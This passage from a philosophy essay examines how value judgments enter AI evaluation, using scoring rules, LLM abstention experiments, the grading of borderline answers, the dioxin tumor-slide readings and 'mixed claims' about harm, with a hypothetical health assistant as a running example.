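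The distinction is useful inside a company that runs a health assistant. Its pharmacists could maintain a database of drug interactions they believe to be real, using a fixed standard of evidence, and other people could decide what the assistant tells patients. But patients may not notice when the pharmacists have suspended judgment. The assistant may answer "I found no established interaction" because the pharmacists thought the evidence was too thin to judge, and a patient could easily take that to mean the combination is safe.

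### Saying less in order to be right

Jeffrey's proposal fails where nobody can justify a particular probability. Gregor Betz defends the value-free ideal, partly for the sake of democratic self-government. He proposes that scientists in this position weaken their claims until no reasonable doubt remains. They can give a range, list the possibilities or make a claim conditional on an assumption. An assistant with poor data on a new drug could decline to estimate the risk of bleeding and report only that the drug slows clotting in laboratory tests and that no trial has combined it with warfarin.

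Betz takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as his model. As he reads its guidance, authors who cannot agree on probabilities should give only a range of values, and those who cannot agree on a range should give an order of magnitude. He concedes that someone could still doubt the resulting statements, but he compares this to doubting that the external world exists.

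Stephen John replies that the IPCC does not escape the problem. He argues partly from the legal origin of the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt". Jurors declare a defendant guilty, without hedging, on evidence that leaves some possibility of error. If only heavily hedged claims could meet this standard, no jury could reasonably convict. The phrase therefore seems to refer to a threshold that people can set higher or lower, and hedging does not remove the need to set it.

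Katie Steele had already pointed out that scientists who advise governments often have to translate their beliefs into a coarse official scale. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. If a scientist's evidence supports a probability between 85 and 93 percent, "very likely" may overstate her confidence and "likely" may understate it. Which error is worse depends on what her readers will do. The overseers of a health assistant face the same problem if they teach it to say "rare" or "unlikely" because patients find such words easier than decimals.

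Betz could answer that the scientist should report the range itself. Hicks and colleagues point to a tension that remains with any format. Analysts have reason to say more because they want to state truths, and reason to hedge because they want to avoid error. An assistant that puts a patient's risk between 0 and 100 percent will never be wrong, but it will tell her nothing. A range of 2 to 8 percent could help her, but it could also be wrong. The choice of sources involves the same tension. An assistant that relies only on large trials will repeat fewer false alarms, but it will miss some real dangers that so far appear only in case reports.

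John nevertheless suggests another way to defend a body such as the IPCC. Courts may have a moral reason to demand a high standard of proof, since convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong, but individual jurors apply that standard without weighing anyone's interests. A company could likewise adopt a fixed standard of evidence for practical reasons and have its pharmacists apply it impartially. The pharmacists' work would then be epistemic in a meaningful sense, even though whoever set the standard made a value choice.

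### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can put Jeffrey's proposal into practice by training a model to state probabilities and scoring them against what turns out to be true. Calibration alone is not enough. If 100 of 1,000 pairs of medicines are dangerous, an assistant that gives every pair a 10 percent risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the dangerous pairs from the safe ones. Developers therefore use a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that a forecaster minimizes on average by stating the probability she actually believes (*Proper local scoring rules*, 2011).

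The Brier score is a common example. It squares the difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the real probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1. Squaring is needed here because, if the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome, a model with p = 0.7 would minimize its expected penalty by reporting 1.

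The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also proper. The penalty is −ln q for a true claim and −ln(1 − q) for a false one, so a model that gives zero probability to a true claim receives an infinite penalty. Developers already use this score in pretraining, applying it to the probability the model gave the token that actually came next.

Neither formula contains the ratio of a wrong answer's harm to a right answer's benefit, which any reward for answering or declining has to include. Overseers who disagree completely about acceptable risk can therefore use a proper scoring rule to train a model toward the same probabilities, which is the strongest technical support for Jeffrey's side.

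### The thresholds inside a scoring rule

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for yes-or-no claims is a weighted average of penalties at all possible thresholds. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives the Brier score as such an average. In the derivation, there are many people, and each acts on a claim if the model gives it a probability above her own threshold θ. She loses 2θ if she acts on a false claim and 2(1 − θ) if she fails to act on a true one, so acting becomes worthwhile exactly at θ.

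Suppose the model gives a claim probability x, and people's thresholds for acting on it are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the claim is false, everyone whose threshold is below x acts on it, and the average cost is x². If the claim is true, everyone whose threshold is above x fails to act, and the average cost is (1 − x)². These two costs make up the Brier score, which therefore gives equal weight to every threshold, from that of a person who acts on a 1 percent chance to that of a person who demands 99 percent.

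The logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1, so errors at extreme thresholds matter more than they do under the Brier score.

The difference can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose ten pairs of medicines are all dangerous. Model A assigns a 0.95 probability of danger to nine pairs and 0.01 to the tenth, while Model B assigns 0.65 to all ten. Lower scores are better.

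| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | **0.100** | 0.123 |
| Average log loss | 0.507 | **0.431** |
| Dangerous pairs caught if the assistant warns above 1/7 | 9 | **10** |
| Dangerous pairs caught if it warns above 0.9 | **9** | 0 |

Model A does worse than model B at thresholds between 0.01 and 0.65, where A misses one pair and B misses none, but better between 0.65 and 0.95, where B misses all ten. Under the Brier score, A loses 0.086 in the lower range and gains 0.108 in the upper one. Under log loss, it loses 0.417 and gains 0.342. More than half of the 0.417 comes from thresholds below 0.1, which hardly affect the Brier result. Someone who thinks a missed interaction is six times as bad as a needless warning should warn when the probability is above 1/7 and would prefer model B for these pairs, but a developer who ranked the models by Brier score would give her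 model A.

Such reversals also occur with real forecasts. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the two scores rank two forecasting systems, ASSA and MCSTAT, in opposite orders.

A defender of Jeffrey can reply that the scores disagree only about imperfect models. Every strictly proper rule gives its best expected score to the true probabilities, so the goal itself contains no preference about risk. A developer may also have a purely theoretical reason for picking one rule. The logarithmic score, for example, is essentially the only proper rule whose penalty depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, as *Proper local scoring rules* explains. (The condition has force only when there are more than two possible outcomes.)

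That reply is right about the goal, but overseers always have to choose between imperfect models, and their reason for a choice doesn't change how it affects patients. Schervish's result also shows that the choice of scoring rule makes no difference when a new version of the assistant does at least as well as the old one at every threshold, since every proper rule will then rank it at least as high. But if the new version does better at some thresholds and worse at others, the overseer has to decide whose decisions matter more.

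Overseers can also choose the weights deliberately. Any set of nonnegative weights produces a proper score, so they could put most of the weight on the range of probabilities in which patients and doctors decide whether to stop a medicine. For medical prediction, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) instead fixes how serious one kind of error is relative to the other and averages over the different patient populations in which a system might operate. A hospital that uses such a score has to state how much worse it considers one error than the other, which makes the value choice easier to find.

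### Telling a model where to stop

Jeffrey's division of labor would be easy to apply if overseers could train a model's probabilities once and let each user set the threshold in an instruction. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow such instructions. The researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. The models first had to answer every question, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen answer, calibrated on another 1,000 questions.

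The researchers then repeated the questions at confidence thresholds from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten. They told each model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be correct and to give the answer only if this estimate exceeded the threshold. Otherwise, it should output the number 5 to signal a request to consult an all-knowing model. This produced 11,000 decisions per model.

OpenAI's GPT-4o declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, and the accuracy of its remaining answers increased by about 1.1 percentage points for each ten-point rise. Its earlier confidence and the instructed threshold affected its decisions almost equally, while question difficulty had very little additional effect. This is roughly what one would expect if the model compares a belief with a separate standard.

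However, GPT-4o did not apply the standard as instructed. When it was 80 percent confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80 percent, but it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of about 46 percent. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that it declined 47 percent of the questions at a threshold of 10 percent. A random guess among four answers is right 25 percent of the time, so it should have answered all of them.

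The models also differed in how they weighed confidence against the threshold. If a model follows the rule exactly, one additional point of confidence offsets one point of threshold. The actual figures were 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. The same instruction therefore produces a different policy in each model. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly weigh errors and unnecessary refusals differently, perhaps as a result of training.

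The instruction initially seemed to have little effect on Gemma. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5 percent of the questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80 percent of the questions at a threshold of 100 percent. For the main test, they used the one that led it to decline every question. Gemma can therefore respond to a threshold, but the researchers chose the wording for its effect, so the result does not show how Gemma would respond to an ordinary user's wording.

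Moon found an even stronger effect of wording in 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75 percent, the models declined 20 percent of the questions on average. When he added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91 percent. With that line, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the rate by less than one point. The models still barely responded to the threshold when he gave them the probability that a given answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers.

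Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model to apply thresholds of 50 and 90 percent, then tested it at 30 percent, which it had not been trained on. It answered 31 percent of the questions at a threshold of 50 but only 17 percent at 30, even though the lower threshold should have led it to answer more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, this version answered 93 percent of the questions at a threshold of 75, where it had previously declined nearly all of them.

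Overseers can avoid these problems by having the model supply a probability and letting a separate program apply the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested this with ten models on very hard questions, with penalties of 10 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalties rose, as Jeffrey would want from a report of belief. All ten models scored better when the researchers applied the correct threshold to that confidence than when the models decided whether to answer. But they all still scored below zero, the score for declining every question, because they were far too confident. The models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have appeared since.

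An external threshold also fails if the probabilities are inaccurate, as it did when Terven and colleagues tried theirs on new questions. In Moon's tests, a 50 percent threshold worked well when he had calibrated the probabilities on questions from the same collections as the test questions. When he calibrated them on trivia and tested the system on a set that included many obscure topics, a 75 percent threshold produced worse results than declining every question.

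It is also unclear which number should count as a model's belief. Kumaran and colleagues compared the probabilities models assigned to their answers with the confidence they expressed in words when asked afterwards. The two measures correlated only at about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict when a model would decline to answer. The answer probabilities also changed once the researchers stated a threshold, partly because the model now assigned some probability to declining. An overseer who wants an estimate unaffected by the stakes should therefore obtain it before mentioning them.

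### When the model has to act

Jeffrey's proposal assumes that someone else will make the decision. He knew that decisions do not come in degrees, and he illustrated this with skating on Lake Carnegie. A person who is 80 percent sure that the ice will hold can express this by offering odds of four to one. But if the ice breaks under her, she cannot "fall in only part way". She has to skate or stay on the shore, and the sensible choice depends on how much she wants to skate and how much she minds getting wet.

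AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, are often in the skater's position. Suppose a company connects its health assistant to an automatic pill dispenser. A patient's new prescription may interact with her blood thinner, and the assistant puts the risk at 5 percent. At eight in the evening, the dispenser either releases the blood thinner or holds it back. Holding it back is also risky, because a patient who misses doses may have a stroke. The assistant can record its estimate, but that does not determine what the dispenser should do.

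The company could program the assistant to ask the patient or a pharmacist whenever it is unsure. This preserves Jeffrey's arrangement for the difficult cases, and it resembles the option to consult an all-knowing model in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. But the assistant needs a rule for when to ask. If it asks about every risk above 0.1 percent, the pharmacist may receive hundreds of messages a day and stop reading them carefully. If it asks only about risks above 20 percent, it will decide most of the risky cases alone. Unlike skating, some actions can also be taken in part. For example, the assistant could dispense one day's pills instead of a month's supply while the pharmacist checks.

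Users could also state their values in advance. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposes that scientists state their conclusions conditionally. For example, a seismologist who estimates a 5 percent chance of a major earthquake could tell residents to leave if they consider being at home during an earthquake at least 20 times as bad as an unnecessary evacuation. Similarly, a doctor and her patient could decide beforehand how to weigh a missed dose against a possible bleed, and the assistant could apply their weighting each evening. The company would still have to choose a weighting for patients who never specify one.

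## How answers come to be counted as errors

To check whether a model's 5 percent risks are accurate, someone must first sort past cases by whether they turned out badly. Every error rate and scoring rule also depends on someone having marked answers right or wrong. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave decisions to others. Douglas argues that scientists have already taken risks on other people's behalf by the time they have a probability to report, and that public decision-makers cannot weigh these risks because they never hear of them.

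Douglas follows the order of a research paper. Researchers choose a method, describe what they observed and interpret the results, and they can make a mistake at each step. The method may be unreliable, a tissue sample they counted as cancerous may be harmless, or an assumption behind their interpretation may be false. Hempel had discussed only the final step of accepting a hypothesis. Douglas concludes that when mistakes at the earlier steps would foreseeably hurt people, researchers have to weigh that harm at those steps too. She says they should use it only to decide which mistake to risk, never as evidence for a conclusion they would like.

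Her main example is research on dioxin. Toxicologists give rats the chemical for two years, close to their natural lifespan, then examine their organs for tumors. Some undosed rats also develop tumors, so the researchers need a rule for how large a difference between the groups counts as an effect. A stricter rule makes them miss more real effects, so regulators may allow too much dioxin, while a laxer one produces more false alarms, so industry may pay for needless controls. Laboratories usually space their doses by a factor of ten, so a single missed effect can put the supposedly safe dose at least ten times too high. Larger groups would reduce both kinds of error, but in the mid-1990s a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

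### Three readings of the same slides

In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the first long-term cancer study of dioxin, which became central to how regulators set limits. They gave three groups of 50 female rats different daily doses, measured in nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight, and compared them with 86 rats given no dioxin. Pathologists read the liver slides at least three times. Douglas (2000) reports how many rats they found to have liver tumors, benign or malignant.

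| Daily dose | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 ng/kg | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 ng/kg | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 ng/kg | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Nobody repeated the experiment between readings. Robert Squire reread the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1990, at the paper industry's request, a private contractor assembled seven pathologists to read them again. By then the profession had adopted new categories for abnormal growths in rat livers, hoping to make such readings clearer. The seven still disagreed about how to apply the categories, so they voted. A published account of the reading describes agreement among at least four of them as "consensus", which Douglas points out is only a simple majority.

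The difficulty extended beyond these slides. According to the Risk Assessment Forum's *Proliferative Hepatocellular Lesions of the Rat*, scientists disagreed sharply about whether certain growths in rat livers were tumors. In some experiments, such growths shrank after researchers stopped giving the chemical that caused them.

All three readings show significantly more tumors at the two higher doses than in the undosed rats, and no significant increase at the lowest dose. But they differ in how dangerous dioxin looks. At 10 nanograms, the share of rats with tumors was about 35 percentage points higher than among undosed rats in the 1980 reading, and about 16 points higher in the 1990 reading. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

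The reading for the paper industry produced the lowest counts, but the 1990 team also used newer categories, so the counts alone cannot show that anyone favored a client. Douglas's argument doesn't depend on anyone having done so. A pathologist who treats every doubtful growth as cancer will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms than one who treats them all as harmless. Even an honest pathologist has to classify doubtful slides one way or the other, and people outside the laboratory suffer the consequences if she is wrong.

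### What blinding can and cannot do

An obvious remedy is to hide each rat's dose from the pathologists. A pathologist who doesn't know whether a slide comes from a dosed rat can't favor either group or predict the consequences of misreading it. If doubtful slides are equally common in all groups, a habit of strict or lenient reading also shifts every group's count by a similar amount, so the differences between groups stay roughly the same. Douglas supports blinding for these reasons, above all because it stops people from seeing what they want to see.

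Blinding could not fully work for the Kociba slides because the two higher doses had also poisoned the rats' livers, and a pathologist can see that damage under a microscope. Most of the doubtful growths were in these same groups. The readers could therefore tell that judging doubtful growths leniently would make dioxin look safer, and Douglas argues that they had to take responsibility for that effect.

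Even perfect blinding would have solved only part of the problem. If most of the doubtful slides come from dosed rats, a strict reader and a lenient reader will reach different estimates of the danger even if neither knows where any slide came from. A blinded reader can't choose her standard to suit a result, but she still has to decide how strict to be.

### The dispute over a safe dose

Even scientists who accepted the same counts disagreed about how to interpret them. The rats given 1 nanogram of dioxin had no significant excess of tumors, which could mean that small doses are harmless or only that the study was too small to detect the harm.

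Toxicologists traditionally assume that every poison is harmless below some dose. Research on radiation suggests that a smaller dose lowers the risk of cancer but never eliminates it, because a single damaged cell can grow into a tumor. US regulators make the same assumption about chemicals that damage DNA. Dioxin fits neither case neatly, because it seems to promote the growth of cells that are already cancerous without damaging DNA.

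Those who doubted that a safe dose exists argued that groups of 50 rats were too small to rule out a risk that would matter to a regulator responsible for millions of people. If 1 nanogram gave one extra rat in a hundred a tumor, there would be about a 60 percent chance that none of the 50 would show it. Those who believed in a safe dose pointed to the damaged livers. In the 1990 reading, 8 of the 9 livers with tumors at the middle dose and all 18 at the highest dose showed signs of poisoning, while none did at the lowest dose or among undosed rats. A poisoned liver regrows quickly, and the rapid growth may produce the tumors. If so, a dose too small to poison the liver should not cause cancer there. The doubters replied that poisoning and tumors may occur together without one causing the other, and that dioxin also promotes tumors in other organs.

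Both interpretations were plausible, and regulators acted on both. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States. Douglas thinks a scientist choosing between the interpretations should consider who would suffer if she chose wrongly. A defender of Jeffrey would prefer her to assign each interpretation a probability. But she would have to compute those probabilities from tumor counts that already depend on the pathologists' decisions about doubtful slides.

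### Two hundred answers

People who mark a model's answers are in much the same position as the pathologists. Suppose the company with the health assistant gives two candidate models, A and B, the same 200 questions. Pharmacists mark each answer as right, wrong or borderline. A borderline answer might correctly say that a painkiller raises the risk of bleeding when taken with warfarin, but leave out the signs that mean the patient should see a doctor.

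| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear errors | 10 | 25 |
| Borderline answers | 40 | 10 |
| Error rate if borderline answers pass | **5%** | 12.5% |
| Error rate if each counts as half an error | 15% | 15% |
| Error rate if borderline answers fail | 25% | **17.5%** |

The company will release model A if borderline answers pass and model B if they fail. Giving these answers half marks produces a tie, which any slightly higher or lower weight would break. Leaving them out favors A, which has more of them, because the error rates are then about 6 percent for A and 13 percent for B.

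The pharmacists can agree about every fact in the 400 answers and still disagree about which model is better. Compared with model A, model B gives patients 15 more answers that are clearly wrong and 30 fewer that are incomplete. If only the harm to patients counts, B is better when an incomplete answer is, on average, more than half as bad as a wrong one. Evidence about how patients act on incomplete answers would help the company estimate this, but the company would still have to compare different kinds of harm.

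Hiding the models' names from the pharmacists is worthwhile because it prevents favoritism. But as with the slides, a stricter rule still hurts A more, whoever applies it, because A has four times as many borderline answers as B.

The marks also determine what a reported probability means. Suppose the developers train a separate component to estimate the probability that an answer from model A is wrong. The component will learn an average risk of 5 percent if the pharmacists passed borderline answers, and 25 percent if they failed them. Both versions can be perfectly calibrated, because calibration compares the predictions with the marks. A proper scoring rule also rewards the component only for predicting the pharmacists' marks.

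Jeffrey's side has a good reply, which is to report the two categories separately. The company could state that 5 percent of model A's answers are clearly wrong and 20 percent are borderline, and let a hospital apply its own weights. This is much better than a single number, but someone still has to decide where "right" ends and "borderline" begins. A pharmacist who expects every answer to list the warning signs will draw that line differently from one who expects only the main fact. The company could also publish how the votes split. If seven pharmacists mark each answer and only the majority verdict is recorded, a vote of four to three looks the same as a unanimous one.

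During training, the marks affect how the assistant answers. If developers reward borderline answers, the assistant will give more of them, and if they penalize such answers, it may give longer ones with more warnings. A rule written for the pharmacists' convenience can thus affect how the assistant speaks to patients.

### When a program does the marking

Developers often use automated graders because people cannot mark millions of answers. The simplest kind accepts an answer only if it matches an entry on a list. Terven and colleagues audited such a grader after their experiment on when a model should decline to answer. They sampled 150 responses, ChatGPT proposed a mark for each, and one person reviewed them all. The reviewer confirmed all 64 responses that the grader had marked correct, but also accepted 40 that it had marked as errors. These counts do not give the grader's overall error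 rate, because the researchers deliberately sampled different types of response. The review was also not fully independent, since the reviewer could see the list of accepted answers.

Fixing most of those 40 marks needs no judgment about harm. If the grader rejected a right answer because its wording was not on the list, changing the mark is an epistemic correction. Three further responses remained unclear, so Terven and colleagues recalculated their results under all eight ways of marking them right or wrong. On the set of questions that contained these responses, their method beat the older filter by between 0.0148 and 0.0158 points per question in every case. Nobody had to decide how to mark the three responses, because the conclusion did not depend on it.

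With 3 unclear answers, it is easy to show that marking them differently would not change the outcome. In the example of models A and B, there are 50 unclear answers, and the outcome depends on how they are marked. An overseer can check whether the marking matters by computing the results under the most lenient and the strictest rules.

A more flexible grader, such as a language model that judges whether an answer means the same as the accepted one, can fix the wording problem, but someone has to decide when the grader is good enough to use. In an earlier phase of the project, such a grader gave the expected verdict on 44 of 56 test cases that required judgment. The researchers did not adopt it because their acceptance threshold was 90 percent agreement.

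Sometimes nobody can know the correct label for a case. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studies programs that predict whether patients will recover after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody can find out whether she would have woken up. Developers can fill in the missing outcomes using several equally defensible methods, each based on untestable assumptions. The paper argues that choosing among these methods arbitrarily may be unethical when the choice has serious consequences.

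### Which questions, and what the failures mean

The health assistant's overseers make a choice of method when they decide which questions to ask, before they mark any answers. Suppose the assistant gets 2 percent of questions about common medicines wrong and 20 percent of those about rare ones. On a test with 180 common and 20 rare questions, its expected error rate is 3.8 percent. With 100 of each, it is 11 percent. The first test measures how often the assistant is wrong on the mix of questions patients usually ask. An overseer might defend it as neutral for that reason, but patients who take rare medicines may care more about how often the assistant is wrong for people like them. The overseer could also weight questions by how badly a wrong answer would hurt someone.

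Once the answers are marked, someone has to interpret the results. An assistant that gives a dangerous answer to one in a hundred questions about a rare drug has about a 60 percent chance of getting through a 50-question test without a mistake. Overseers who see a perfect score may therefore wrongly conclude that it handles the drug well. They can run a longer test or restrict the assistant in the meantime, and their decision depends partly on how they weigh a delay against an injury.

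Failures can also have more than one possible explanation. If most of model B's clear errors concern herbal remedies, the model may lack the facts, or it may have them but answer too confidently. More training data would address the first problem, and a stronger incentive to decline would address the second. Testing can often show which explanation is right, so this is largely a factual question, but a company that has to act before testing is finished risks choosing the wrong fix.

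A similar problem arises when people draw general lessons from test scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which machine learning models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If observers wrongly concluded that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments might give up useful policies. If they wrongly concluded the opposite, governments might waste money on programs that fail the people they are meant to help. The contest measured only how well the entries predicted. How much evidence people should want before generalizing from it depends partly on the consequences of each mistake.

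### Courts, banks and cancer screening

Philosophers have extended Douglas's argument to machine learning, starting with programs simpler than language models. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, examined programs that estimate whether a convicted person will commit another crime, which some US courts have consulted in sentencing. He argues that these programs reflect values much as human decisions do, because their designers have to make trade-offs, including when they choose data. The marking problem is especially plain here because nobody can observe every crime, so designers need a substitute such as a new arrest or a new conviction. Someone who is arrested again but acquitted counts as a repeat offender only if the designers use arrests.

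Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, discusses how errors are weighted in training binary classifiers, which sort cases into two groups, such as loan applicants who are likely or unlikely to repay. Training adjusts the classifier to make the total penalty for its mistakes as small as possible, so somebody has to set the penalty for each kind of mistake. A bank that wants to grow will set a higher penalty for turning away good customers, while a cautious bank will set a higher penalty for accepting bad ones. The two banks can train on the same records and end up with different classifiers.

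Developers who don't assign weights to different kinds of mistakes in effect treat them all as equal, which Karaca shows can be misleading. If 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99 percent accurate but misses every case. In his view, the data cannot determine how much weight each kind of mistake should get, so the people who build a classifier have to draw on social values.

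This partly answers Jeffrey, since the builders fix the balance of errors before any user receives a result. It is most convincing for programs that produce only a verdict, like the one in Karaca's loan example. A bank could instead train a program to estimate the probability of repayment and weigh the costs of errors afterwards, as Jeffrey would advise. But the program would still learn from labeled records, and someone would have to decide whether a customer who paid six months late counted as having repaid.

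Other philosophers think such claims go too far. Karaca cites two critics of a similar argument about climate models. Wendy Parker holds that the argument exaggerates how much social values affect estimates of uncertainty, and Margaret Morrison holds that making such estimates can be purely epistemic even if it involves subjective elements. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, argues that it is too quick to conclude that algorithms contain values merely because more than one model fits the data, since designers often have good epistemic reasons for preferring one algorithm to another. But he agrees that putting those reasons into practice inevitably brings in other values.

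In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) treats such choices as a reason for optimism. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had warned that machine learning may push scientists out of the center of science because nobody can interpret what happens inside the programs. Ratti replies that scientists keep some control as long as a program's results meet the standards of their field, which he calls *tracking*, and someone can understand in terms of those standards how the program produced them, which he calls *tracing*. Both come in degrees. A program that recognizes cancer from an irrelevant mark on the image fails at tracking, however accurate it seems. But people still choose the data and the measures of success, which gives them partial control even over a program they cannot fully interpret.

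To exercise that control, they have to decide what a vague aim such as "representative data" means and which aim to prefer when two conflict. Ratti is mainly interested in epistemic values, but one of his examples also involves the harm that errors do. *Precision* is the share of a program's warnings that are right, and *recall* is the share of real dangers that it catches. When the imaginary company retrained its health assistant to warn more often about drug interactions, recall rose from 80 to 95 percent and precision fell from 61.5 to 40.4 percent. Testers often combine the two in a single score, the F-measure, with a setting β for how much weight recall gets relative to precision. The retraining lowered the assistant's score from 0.70 to 0.57 with β at 1, but raised it from 0.78 to 0.84 with β at 3. A reported change in the score therefore means little unless the report also gives β.

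Ratti adds that the tools influence the people who use them. Cancer researchers usually want to explain how a disease works, but machine learning is better at sorting tumors into types, so those who adopt it may drift toward sorting. Testers of language models are similarly tempted to ask mostly questions with short, fixed answers, because a simple program can mark them.

### Whether better measurement or a fixed rule would settle it

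Some of these choices will disappear as measurement improves. Douglas accepts that when there is almost no chance of error, scientists gain little by considering the consequences of one, and that errors in some research, such as work on beams of atoms, have no foreseeable effect outside the field. Model A's 10 clear errors are similarly uncontroversial, and the company can correct them without deciding what to do about the other 40 answers.

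A later study strengthened the case that dioxin causes cancer, but its liver tumor counts cannot establish that a small dose is safe. The National Toxicology Program's *Target Organs and Levels of Evidence for TR-521* summarizes the study, which the US government ran with five doses instead of three. It found "clear evidence" that dioxin causes cancer in female rats. At 100 nanograms, 25 of 53 rats had one type of liver tumor and 13 had another. At 3 and 10 nanograms, none of the rats had either type. But if the true rate at those doses were 2 percent, a group of 53 rats would still have no tumors about a third of the time.

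Better measurement may not help when the question is how much of something is too much. *Inductive Risk and Regulatory Toxicology* (Hicks 2017) describes a program that predicts whether chemicals act like estrogen. Scientists from the EPA and another US agency tested it on 55 chemicals known to do so. The program clearly identified 38, missed 6 and gave 11 a low but nonzero score. The scientists counted the 11 as detected and reported that the program missed 10.9 percent. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, counted them as missed and arrived at 30.9 percent. A more exact score, such as 0.00738 instead of 0.01, would not have resolved the dispute, because regulators would still have to decide whether such a weak effect should worry them. Many borderline answers from a health assistant are similar, because everyone can see exactly what the answer left out but still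 has to decide whether the omission is an error.

The scientists could have published both figures, as Betz might advise. Hicks reports that they did publish several calculations, but it had not occurred to them that anyone would count the 11 chemicals as missed. He adds that requiring regulators to run every reasonable analysis will delay their action, and that someone has to decide which analyses are reasonable. Delay is less of a worry for language models, since a computer can recalculate an error rate under a different rule in seconds. But a company can still fail to think of the rule its patients would have chosen.

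Like a fixed threshold, a fixed rule for marking can't be changed by anyone who has seen the results, and it lets customers compare scores from year to year. Douglas does not claim that the usual conventions in science have worked badly, although she cites Carl Cranor's argument that they lead to too many misses in the regulation of toxic substances. But if the company decides in advance that borderline answers fail, it will still choose model B, and under the opposite rule, adopted just as early and applied just as consistently, it would choose model A. A convention may have authority because the right people agreed to it, which gives others a reason to accept the choice. People must still use their own judgment to apply it, as the seven pathologists found when they tried to use their profession's new categories.

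As with thresholds, the company can avoid the choice if it finds a model that does better either way. Suppose model C makes 8 clear errors on the same 200 questions and gives 9 borderline answers. Its error rate is 4 percent if borderline answers pass and 8.5 percent if they fail, so it beats A and B under either rule. All the pharmacists could then recommend it, provided they accept the choice of questions and the line between right and borderline.

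## Words such as "biased" and "harmful" that mix fact and value

Suppose an 84-year-old woman asks the health assistant whether she can stop taking a medicine that makes her dizzy. It correctly answers that stopping will relieve the dizziness but raise her risk of a stroke. She stops, walks to the market every day for three years, and then dies of a stroke. If she had kept taking the medicine, she would have lived for five years, mostly in a chair. Even if the company's overseers knew all this, they could disagree about whether the answer harmed her. One might say it did because she lost two years of life, while another might say it didn't because she gained three good years.

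Rudner's and Douglas's arguments cannot explain this disagreement, because they concern the risk of error and these overseers face no such risk. Reporting probabilities, as Jeffrey advised, would not help either. If a company announces that an answer has a 5 percent chance of being harmful, patients still need to know what the company counts as harm.

### Mixed claims

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls statements of this kind *mixed claims*. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or a statistical relation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgment. One of her examples is the finding that people with long commutes have lower well-being. Psychologists may measure well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, as satisfaction with one's life, or as flourishing, which includes competence,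 relationships and a sense of meaning. The length of a commute is a plain fact, but the choice among these measures depends on a judgment about what makes a life go well. A researcher may not notice this choice because she uses her field's standard questionnaire and so adopts the judgment of the field's founders.

Alexandrova distinguishes mixed claims from inductive risk because such claims would depend on values even if scientists stopped letting moral considerations affect how much evidence they demand. "This answer is harmful" is a mixed claim. Research might show that the answer led someone to live a shorter and more active life, but it can't show whether that life is worse than a longer one.

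Many mixed claims are uncontroversial. Nobody would deny that an answer recommending a lethal dose is harmful, and the overseers could justify correcting it without calling it harmful, by showing that the dose was wrong. Mixed claims cause difficulty when people agree on what an answer did but disagree on whether that was bad.

Overseers could define words such as "harmful" so that their own failures don't count. Definitions do rule out some findings. Alexandrova points out that a researcher who measures well-being by life satisfaction can never find that a constant complainer's life is going well. But she thinks a claim that mixes fact and value can still be impartial if values play no further part once researchers have settled their measures, methods and standard of evidence. For example, a company that defines a harmful answer as one that sends a patient to the hospital may still find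 that its new assistant gives more harmful answers than the old one.

### Claims that a model is aligned

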